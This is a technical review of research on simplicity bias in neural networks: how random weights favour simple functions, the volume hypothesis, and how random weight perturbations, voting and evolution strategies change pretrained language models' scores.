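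Earlier work attributed the navigability of such landscapes to the large number of neutral mutations. In the new analysis, the expected number of peaks depends only on the evolvability of the connected pieces, because a piece with evolvability ε has a probability of 1/(ε + 1) of being a peak. The share of genotypes on peaks depends on both the evolvability and the sizes of the pieces. Robustness matters only because it tends to accompany higher evolvability. Maps with low average evolvability are unlikely to be navigable.

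High evolvability also raises the average fitness of the remaining peaks. A peak's fitness is the highest of ε + 1 random values, which averages (ε + 1)/(ε + 2) if the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the threshold unit, this average is 0.91 for "always 0" and 0.75 for AND. Large neutral sets usually have high evolvability, so a population is unlikely to end up on a broad peak of low fitness.

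Drifting through neutral sets also reduces the number of different phenotypes on the way to a target. Martin and colleagues looked for routes from a dot to a beetle-shaped biomorph. The shortest took 13 mutations, and the probability that 13 random mutations would follow one such route exactly is about 5 × 10^(−17). Other routes take more mutations but pass through fewer different shapes, because many of their steps are neutral, so fitness has to rise fewer times for the whole route to be passable.

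Assigning fitness at random is a deliberately simple baseline. Dingle and colleagues suggest that phenotypes with low conditional complexity relative to each other may also tend to have similar fitness. If so, real landscapes would be smoother than random ones, because mutation favours such phenotypes. Dingle and colleagues left this for later work.

Even on a navigable landscape, a population may not find a path to higher fitness. In the simulations by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, a path of neutral and beneficial mutations always led to the target, even in the runs where the target never appeared. Whether a path exists depends on which phenotypes can mutate into each other, however rarely, while the time a population needs to find it depends on how probable those mutations are.

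## Which functions random weights produce, and whether training follows them

Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, two of the researchers behind the biomorph study, had earlier applied the complexity bound to neural networks. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly drew a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. The units were ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

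The largest sample had 10 billion settings. If all functions were equally likely, it would almost certainly contain no function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and their probabilities closely followed a simple curve:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

Here r is a function's rank, starting from the most common, and N is the number of functions. On this curve the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The sample covers only about ten of those orders, and the rest is extrapolation.

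As the bound requires, all the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as other measures of complexity rose, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues also used a larger image-recognition network with random weights to label 1,000 photographs, and again the more probable labellings were simpler.

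### Why lopsided functions are common

The bound doesn't imply that any function is frequent. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bias exists in a very simple case, the threshold unit without its added number b. Suppose the unit has n inputs and outputs 1 for T of the possible input combinations. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the signs of the others, then T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

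We can see why by fixing the sizes of the weights and choosing only their signs at random. T then equals the number of subsets of these sizes whose sum exceeds the total size of the negative weights. For sizes 2 and 1, the subsets have sums 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Negative weights | Their total size | Subsets with a larger sum (T) | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | OR |
| w2 (size 1) | 1 | 2 | x1 |
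| w1 (size 2) | 2 | 1 | x2 AND NOT x1 |
| both | 3 | 0 | Always 0 |

Every choice of signs gives a different T, and all choices are equally likely, so every value of T is too.

With seven inputs, each value of T has a probability of 1/128. Only "always 0" has T = 0, so it gets all of that probability. Seven functions share the 1/128 for T = 1. Far more functions share the 1/128 for each T near 64, so each gets very little on average. An individual function therefore tends to be more likely under random weights if it gives nearly the same answer everywhere. Such functions have low entropy, meaning that their outputs divide unevenly between 0 and 1. They are also simple, because a short list of exceptions describes them.

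Adding b strengthens the bias toward lopsided functions. Adding ReLU layers does too, as Mingard and colleagues proved for infinitely wide networks. Lopsidedness explains only part of the bias toward simple functions, because among functions with exactly 64 ones, simple patterns such as 0101… were still more probable than others.

### Weakening the bias

These experiments leave open whether the bias helps networks to generalize, meaning to give correct answers on inputs outside the training data. To find out, researchers have to change the bias and see whether generalization changes too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, changed it by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. In a deep tanh network with large random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, a regime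 that physicists call chaotic. The simplicity bias is weaker in this regime, whereas in ReLU networks it barely changes with the size of the weights.

Their network had ten layers and again seven inputs. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_w, which they varied from 1 to 8. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

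The bias toward simple functions persists in the chaotic regime. Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. At σ_w = 8, the probability falls more slowly, so complex functions dominate. Training usually ended on a function more complex than the target at σ_w = 8, and often on a simpler one at σ_w = 1.

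Changing σ_w could also affect training in other ways, so Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions without using any information about training. They multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of complexity K by the probability that a function of that complexity fits m training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits the examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of σ_w.

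### From random weights to trained ones

Nobody trains a large network by drawing weights until they happen to fit the data. To compare that procedure with real training, researchers define two probabilities for each function f and training set S. P_B(f|S) is the probability of f if we draw weights at random and keep only the draws that fit S:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

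P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit every example in the training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training on S from random starting weights ends on f. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

Suppose the training data require the threshold unit with 27 settings to output 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Fifteen settings fit the data. Twelve of them compute "always 0", and the other three compute x2, AND, and x2 AND NOT x1, one each. P_B is therefore 80% for "always 0" and about 7% for each of the other functions.

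A theorem connects P(S) with generalization. If we choose functions according to P_B, their expected error ε on new data satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If all labellings of 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000). With δ = 0.05, the theorem would then bound the error at about 50%, no better than guessing. If the bias raises P(S) to 2^(−1,000), the bound falls to about 6.8% for the same δ. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this theorem to explain why networks generalize, but they had to assume that SGD finds each fitting function with roughly the same probability as random sampling would.

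Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In the main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting each run from new random weights and stopping it when the network made no training errors. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10^30 functions. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they calculated P_B from a million samples of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes an infinitely wide random network exactly.

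SGD and random sampling mostly produced the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random sample. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and a given function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Fewer than one function in 10^24 makes three or fewer errors on the test images, so both methods drew from the same tiny fraction of the functions the network could compute.

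The agreement was also strong for pictures of clothing, and somewhat weaker for film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. It held for four variants of SGD, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement between P_B and P_SGD to the sizes of regions in weight space. P_B measures how much of the space computes f, and P_SGD measures how many starting points lead to f. If P_B varies by many orders of magnitude across functions, other influences on training should rarely be large enough to reverse the functions' order. They compare this to how evolving RNA populations find common structures first. Both searches stop at the first success, so the explanation doesn't require them to explore the whole space.

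If this explanation is right, the agreement should break down when the bias is weak, and it did. When 20% of the training labels were random, SGD still found nearly all the functions that were probable under random sampling. But only 24% of the training runs produced one of these shared functions, and the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for random sampling.

The smaller differences depend on the details of training. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, Adam's test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the large batches lowered the error to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches reduced the error instead. An idealized version of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, did not find the functions that about a third of the SGD runs produced.

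The experiment compared only the most probable functions, because the others never appear in a sample. P_B and P_SGD could therefore differ greatly for rare functions without the experiment detecting it. Two other limits are that it used a calculation for infinitely wide networks instead of random draws, and that each test set had at most 100 examples.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis, named by Chiang and colleagues in 2022, is that networks generalize because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training samples weights exactly in proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think this strong form is probably false for real networks,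 because gradient descent quickly shrinks differences in the weights along steep directions of the loss and leaves them in place along flat ones. They prefer a weaker version, in which volume determines which region training reaches but not where in the region it stops.

Scherlis and Belrose also developed a way to estimate the volume around a single trained network. They start at its weights, move in a random direction and find the distance r at which the outputs have changed by a set amount. The volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions, where n is the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger counts for about 10^134,000 times as much. The average therefore depends on rare directions with large r that random sampling will almost certainly miss, so the estimate is far too low. They improve it by sampling more often from directions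 in which the loss is flat, identified from records that Adam keeps during training.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random starting weights would land in the neighbourhood of the trained model is one in 10^360,000,000. The neighbourhood contains weights whose predictions differ from the trained model's by at most 0.01 nats on average, a small amount on a standard scale for comparing probability distributions. The probability is so small mainly because the model has so many weights. The 360 million zeros amount to about 12 per weight, and making the cutoff ten times stricter would add about 15 million zeros.

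This estimate covers only one region of weight space, so it is not the probability that random weights would behave like Pythia. Other regions can compute the same function, for instance after reordering the units in a layer. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate the estimate is even for the region they measured. The volume hypothesis concerns how a trained network's volume compares with that of other networks that fit the same data, so the figure isn't evidence against it.

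One such comparison used image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One network was trained normally, and another was "poisoned" by being rewarded for errors on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts. Volume also shrank during training as the networks learned more.

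### Small training sets

Direct tests of the hypothesis have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that it generalized worse than a network trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and a sampling method from physics, and found that typical weights that fit the data often did at least as well as those found by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference.

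They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of settings. Their method flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalty each combination needs for all of them to be visited equally often gives an estimate of how many settings produce it. For their basic network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with the accuracy after training. Both datasets have ten categories.

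| Dataset | Training images | Typical fitting weights | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 images, trained networks are roughly twice as accurate as typical weights that fit the same images, so volume alone is a poor explanation. The advantage is much smaller with 600 images, though still 5 to 14 percentage points across all the networks, and it didn't shrink with every increase in the number of images. The trend fits the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images, but nobody has tested one type of network across the whole range. Fine-tuning sets are often small too, so the choice of training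 method may matter more there, although starting from a pretrained model changes the problem.

Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a function generalizes well depends on the data it is later applied to, so the claim that good solutions take up a large volume is partly a claim about that data. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights.

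### Whether training forgets where it started

If random weights have a simplicity bias, how long training preserves it may matter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier from starting weights of 25 different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this range. With Adam, the range was about four percentage points. A standard recipe, with a higher learning rate and weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed the effect and gave the highest accuracy, 94.2%.

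A model with two weights, a and b, shows how the effect of the starting weights can survive training. The output is abx, the loss is (abx − y)², and training uses infinitely small steps. Then a² − b² never changes, because any change in a² comes with an equal change in b². Suppose the only example has x = 1 and y = 1. Training from small, almost equal positive values ends near a = b = 1, and training from a = 1.94 and b = 0 ends near a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both results compute the same function, but at different points in its neutral set. If the target y then changes slightly, a gradient step with the same learning rate changes ab about twice as much at the second point as at the first, because the change is proportional to a² + b².

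Real training erases this kind of memory at a rate that depends on the method. If η is the learning rate at each step, B the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay, Das and colleagues find that forgetting follows three running totals:

- the sum of η²/B for plain SGD
- the sum of λη for weight decay
- the sum of η for Adam and similar methods

This explains why the extra passes made so little difference. At a low learning rate, η² is tiny, and the total for SGD was only about 0.012 after 5,000 passes.

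Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from training, not from the map from weights to functions, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They varied only the size of the starting weights, and their networks rescale the signals after most layers, so multiplying the weights of such a layer by a constant hardly changes the function. Changing the size of the starting weights therefore probably had little effect on the initial functions, and mainly affected how much each training step could change them. Even if training erases the influence of the starting weights, each function still takes up the same share of weight space. The experiment does show that networks with the same architecture and data can all fit the training set and still differ by 26 points on new images, which is a large difference for an effect that is secondary under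 the volume hypothesis.

### Other architectures favour other functions

The simplicity bias is a property of particular network designs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The algorithm repeatedly trained new networks and adjusted the function to improve their accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting function was hardly better than a ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended on a smooth version that engineers already use.

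On other problems the ReLU was clearly not the best choice. In tables of data, a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks usually do worse on such data than decision trees, which split it using yes-or-no questions. The new functions closed that gap across 16 datasets, and the improvements came with more complex solutions. Improvements also came with more complex solutions when a network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories.

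Transformers, the design behind most language models, gave a similar result. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the transformer's fixed nonlinear functions with ones adapted to a task. On addition of four-digit numbers, the adapted networks learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. Most of the gains on such exercises didn't carry over to other exercises, where many adapted designs did worse than a standard transformer. For English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better. A standard transformer therefore seems to have a bias that suits language fairly well and arithmetic badly. Changing the design changes which functions are easy to learn, even with the same data and training method.

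### Whether this is a universal preference for simplicity

Some accounts of deep learning connect the bias of random networks with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives more probability to sequences with shorter programs. If networks approximated an ideal method of this kind, that might explain why they succeed on so many problems. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that such an ideal exists. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses an argument from Hilary Putnam to show that no method a computer can carry out will eventually predict every computable sequence. Given any such method, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it.

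Simplicity also depends on the programming language in which we measure it. Changing the language changes all program lengths by at most a constant, which becomes negligible for long enough sequences. But for any one sequence, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as we like. Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method succeeds. The method succeeds because it gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and that remains true if we describe the method without mentioning short programs.

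The Oxford results are consistent with all learners doing equally badly when averaged over every possible target. Mingard and colleagues accept this in their 2023 paper and claim only that networks favour simple functions and that real data tend to have simple structure. In the tanh experiment, weakening the bias towards simple functions made networks generalize worse on simple targets, which suggests that the bias helps on such targets. The choice of complexity measure remains a weakness. Several measures agree reasonably well for small logical functions, but that doesn't guarantee they would agree for a language model, where nobody has a comparable way to list the functions or measure their complexity.

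A new theorem connects networks more closely with program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program. If their weights have limited precision, the smallest total weight that can compute a function f is asymptotically proportional to

K(f) / log2 K(f)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. For a program of a million bits, this comes to about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size. A training method that fits the data with the smallest possible weights would thus also find a function with a nearly minimal program, at least for very complex tasks. This gives a reason for weight decay to favour simple functions, but the theorem concerns the best possible solution and doesn't say whether training finds it.

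The result does not carry over easily to random weights. Musat considered increasingly large networks of this kind with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small total weight almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. It remains open whether the first case could still favour functions with short programs.

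## What random changes do to a pretrained model

If a network's trained weights are its genotype, the nearest thing to a mutation is random noise. Researchers usually draw a separate number for each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight. Unlike a point mutation, this noise changes every weight, so σ determines the size of the mutation. The phenotype is usually a score on a set of test questions, which is much coarser than the function the network computes.

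### How much noise a model withstands

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured robustness by moving a model's weights in a random direction and testing it along the way. The direction δ contains one draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, and the model is tested at

weights + αδ

for increasing values of α, which plays the role of σ. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, and each answer counted as either right or wrong.

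Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, kept its mathematics score of 0.84 and its general knowledge score of 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. Its safety score stayed perfect up to α = 0.001. Its programming score fell slowly from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003, then dropped sharply to 0.11 at 0.0055 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call this shape a basin because it has a flat floor and steep walls. They plotted one random direction per model and report that other random directions look nearly the same.

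Larger models have wider basins. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the basin of the 0.5-billion-weight model has hardly any flat floor, and the 32-billion model's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The basin of a small GPT-2 model also widened during pretraining, and adding noise to the weights at every training step widened it much further. After ordinary training, noise with α = 0.02 raised this model's loss from 3.05 to 3.68. After training with noise, the same noise raised it only from 3.11 to 3.19. But more pretraining may not always make a model more robust. Springer and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that models pretrained for too long tolerate noise badly and are harder to fine-tune.

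Whether the basin has a flat floor depends partly on how the model is scored. If the score is the probability the model gives to the correct text, performance changes smoothly and the floor isn't flat. Even inside the basin, a perturbed model often gives the same final answer but words its reasoning differently. The weights in a basin therefore form a neutral set when only the final answer is scored, but not for the model's behaviour as a whole.

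A basin describes only typical directions. Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the most harmful direction, and all the scores collapsed at the smallest step they tried along it. The directions of fine-tuning runs fell between the typical and the most harmful.

### How often noise improves a score

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often noise makes a model better. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

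δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the list of weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is the noise added to the weights, with standard deviation σ = 0.001 for each weight. If 30 out of 1,000 perturbations raise a model's accuracy by at least five points, the density at a five-point margin is 3%. This measure is close to evolvability in Wagner and Altenberg's strict sense, which counts only improvements.

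Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density rose steadily with size at each of several margins. At a margin of zero, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

The figures for zero margin overstate how many perturbations improve a model, because they include perturbations that change nothing. Gan and Isola also sampled the models' words partly at random in these tests, so the same model would score slightly differently each time. A perturbation with no effect on ability would then match or beat the original score about half the time. A density of 60% is only a little above that, and much of the rise from near zero could reflect the wider basins of larger models. The rise at a margin of five points is better evidence that larger models have more improvements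 nearby, although chance contributes there too.

Larger models could be more robust to small weight changes and also have more improvements within reach of such changes. Single RNA sequences show a trade-off between robustness and evolvability, but it need not hold between models of different sizes, because they have different maps from weights to behaviour.

### Whether the improved models are specialists

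A perturbation might improve a model at everything or only at one task. To distinguish these cases, Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks, which covered mathematics, programming, stories and chemistry. They then calculated how strongly the rankings for each pair of tasks were correlated. Their measure, spectral discordance, is

D = 1 − average correlation between tasks

D is 0 if the same perturbations are best at every task, and 1 if the perturbations' rankings on different tasks are unrelated. Its maximum for seven tasks is 7/6, or about 1.17, when the rankings are as opposed as possible. D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, which do better on one task and worse on others.

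D alone can't establish this. If the rankings are unrelated, a perturbation that is good for chemistry is on average middling for mathematics rather than harmful. D would also be close to 1 if the noise did nothing and the rankings were due to chance. Larger models are more robust, so chance may influence their rankings more, which would also make D rise with size. A better test is to select perturbations on one set of questions and check whether they also do well on new ones.

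### Three neighbourhoods in a small network

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. They trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the values before it. The network could then continue a curve by treating its own predictions as further input. They gave it the beginning of a straight line, perturbed its weights 1,000 times with σ = 0.002, and looked for the perturbed networks that continued the line best. The result depended on the pretraining:

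- Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the output. Larger noise did change it, but none of the resulting curves fitted the line.
- After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways. The best of them followed it well, although the original network did not.
- After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

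Gan and Isola call these regimes the needle in a haystack, the thicket and the plateau. In the thicket case, perturbations selected on one sample of curves also helped with new curves of the same type. Variety in the training data put useful alternatives near the pretrained weights. The plateau also shows that solution density can be low for opposite reasons, since a network has no improvements nearby if it is very bad at a task or if it has already mastered it.

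### Guess, select and vote

If improvements are common enough, blind guessing should be able to find them. Gan and Isola tested this with a method they call RandOpt:

1. Draw N sets of random noise, usually 5,000, with σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Add each set to the original weights and score the resulting model on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K models with the highest scores, usually 50.
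4. Give each new question to all K models and return the most common answer.

No guess depends on an earlier one, so they can all run at the same time. With 200 GPUs, 2,000 guesses for the 7-billion-weight model OLMo 3 took 3.2 minutes.

The standard alternatives are PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Gan and Isola gave each method the same amount of training computation. RandOpt needs only one forward pass through the network per answer. GRPO also needs a backward pass and a second model for comparison, so each answer takes about four times as much computation as in RandOpt. PPO takes about seven times as much. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B and includes evolution strategies, which repeat mutation and selection over many rounds.

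| Method | Votes on each answer? | Countdown | GSM8K | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | 10.0% | 79.8% | 58.6% | 38.5% |
| Original model | yes | 12.8% | 82.5% | 60.8% | 43.2% |
| PPO | no | 35.3% | 83.1% | 64.1% | 44.7% |
| GRPO | no | 32.6% | 83.2% | 64.6% | 49.7% |
| Evolution strategies | no | 55.6% | 85.8% | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Evolution strategies | yes | 61.9% | 87.9% | 67.7% | 39.8% |
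| RandOpt | yes | 58.4% | 87.1% | 68.7% | 42.3% |

RandOpt beats PPO and GRPO on the three mathematical tasks but not on chemistry. The methods use equal compute in training, but RandOpt runs 50 models on every test question, whereas PPO and GRPO run one. When evolution strategies also use voting, they do about as well as RandOpt. Gan and Isola reduced the extra compute by fine-tuning a single model on the 50 models' answers, though this step uses gradients. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the fine-tuned model reached 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original model.

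### Formatting, model size and voting

Some of the gains come from presentation, because a strict answer checker marks a correct number as wrong if the model puts it in the wrong place. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that fixing the format added 19.0 points and correcting wrong answers added 12.3, while 0.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from how the model presented its answers, not from new mathematical skill. This is still a change in behaviour, and perhaps the kind that small weight changes produce most easily.

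Another possible explanation is that developers had trained the models to hide some of their abilities and the noise undid that training. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, because OLMo 3's training is public and its base model improved too.

RandOpt's gains also depend on model size. On Countdown, it didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and it did almost nothing for untrained networks of any size. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved slightly. The gains grew quickly from about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the original models got better at the task. The gains level off as the number of guesses increases. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching outside the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.

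Voting accounts for much of the remaining improvement. Suppose each of 50 models has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and otherwise gives one of ten wrong answers with equal probability. On average the correct answer gets 15 votes and each wrong answer gets 3.5, so the answer with the most votes is almost always correct, even though most of the models are wrong. The models have to differ for this to work, but none has to be better than the original.

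In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) reran RandOpt with 1,000 guesses and reported the best single model's score separately from the score of a vote of 20 models. All scores in the table are on new questions.

| Task and model | Original model | Best single guess | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
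| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2% | 14.6% | 36.0% |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |

The single guesses are the fairest measure of what one random mutation can do, and most improved the model only a little. On MATH-500, the selected model beat the original by about five points on the questions used for selection but did slightly worse on new ones. With 1,000 candidates and only 200 questions, some will score well by luck.

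Cendra and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to choose the next perturbation. In 200 tries, it usually found a single model at least as good as the best of 1,000 random perturbations. One run on Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model found a perturbation that scored 34.5% on new questions, compared with an average of 19.7% over ten runs. Later runs didn't find that region again, even when they searched the same subspace, so strong specialists can exist near a model without being common there.

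Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, obtained lower scores than Gan and Isola, but with fewer guesses and fewer voters. With 3,000 guesses and 25 voters, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 35.3% on Countdown and 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with the 52.7% and 76.4% that Gan and Isola reported.

Yoshihara and Hamade then scaled the noise separately for each weight matrix according to its role and sensitivity, because a change of a given size can matter much more in one part of a network than in another. On GSM8K, 25 models made this way, all voting without any selection, did better than the best 25 of 300 models made with ordinary noise. When they compared groups of ten voters, they attributed 85% of the advantage to a better spread of correct answers across questions. Fewer questions had no correct voters, and more had between five and nine.

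### Getting the same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) make the most serious criticism of the thicket explanation in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They first confirmed that RandOpt produces large gains, such as raising the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. They then perturbed less and less of the model. Noise in a single block of layers gave much of the improvement, and noise in one component of the first block gave at least 85% of it.

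Finally, Dufour and colleagues added random numbers to the model's outputs instead of its weights. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, which determines how probable the token is. For each member of the group, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step, so each member had its own fixed preferences for some tokens over others. They selected the best members and let them vote, as in RandOpt. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7% with the same number of guesses. In a larger comparison with 5,000 guesses, the two methods did not differ significantly for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better for three.

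For strong models, even selection was mostly unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues sampled many answers from the unmodified OLMo model with moderate randomness and took the most common one. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt with 5,000 guesses. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model, which made RandOpt look much better than a well-tuned vote.

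Selection helped weaker models, but not always by finding versions that were better at chemistry. On the chemistry task, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached at most 6.9% with ordinary voting and 24.9% with RandOpt. The RandOpt group answered 76% of the questions with the most common reaction class. Giving that answer every time would have scored 31.9%.

These results fit the view that sufficiently small noise has an approximately linear effect on the logits, with each weight's contribution adding to the others. This approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's most likely token at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004. Near the original weights, noise therefore mostly shifts the model between answers that were already probable.

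Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains in models of up to 7 billion weights can be explained without useful structure in weight space. They don't rule out such structure, and larger models may behave differently. In image recognition, they tested a 6.7-billion-weight model on data unlike its training data. Noise in its weights improved accuracy by at most one point, while random adjustments to its outputs improved it by five to six. The single-model gains found by Cendra and colleagues are still evidence that some nearby weight settings are better, but these gains are much smaller than the headline results. Nobody has yet separated changes in format or word choice from changes in skill for those models.

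### Many rounds of mutation

RandOpt uses one round of mutation and selection. Evolution strategies use many, and each round starts from where the last one ended. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights this way. In each round, they make N perturbed copies of the current model and score them. They subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation to get a relative score Z for each copy. The update is

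new weights = old weights + η × average of (Z × noise)

The average is over the N copies, and η is again the learning rate. The update moves the weights towards noise that did better than average and away from noise that did worse. All the copies contribute, including the bad ones, and the method ends with a single model instead of a group.

Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per round, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On Countdown, their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Their method also beat reinforcement learning on the six other models they tested.

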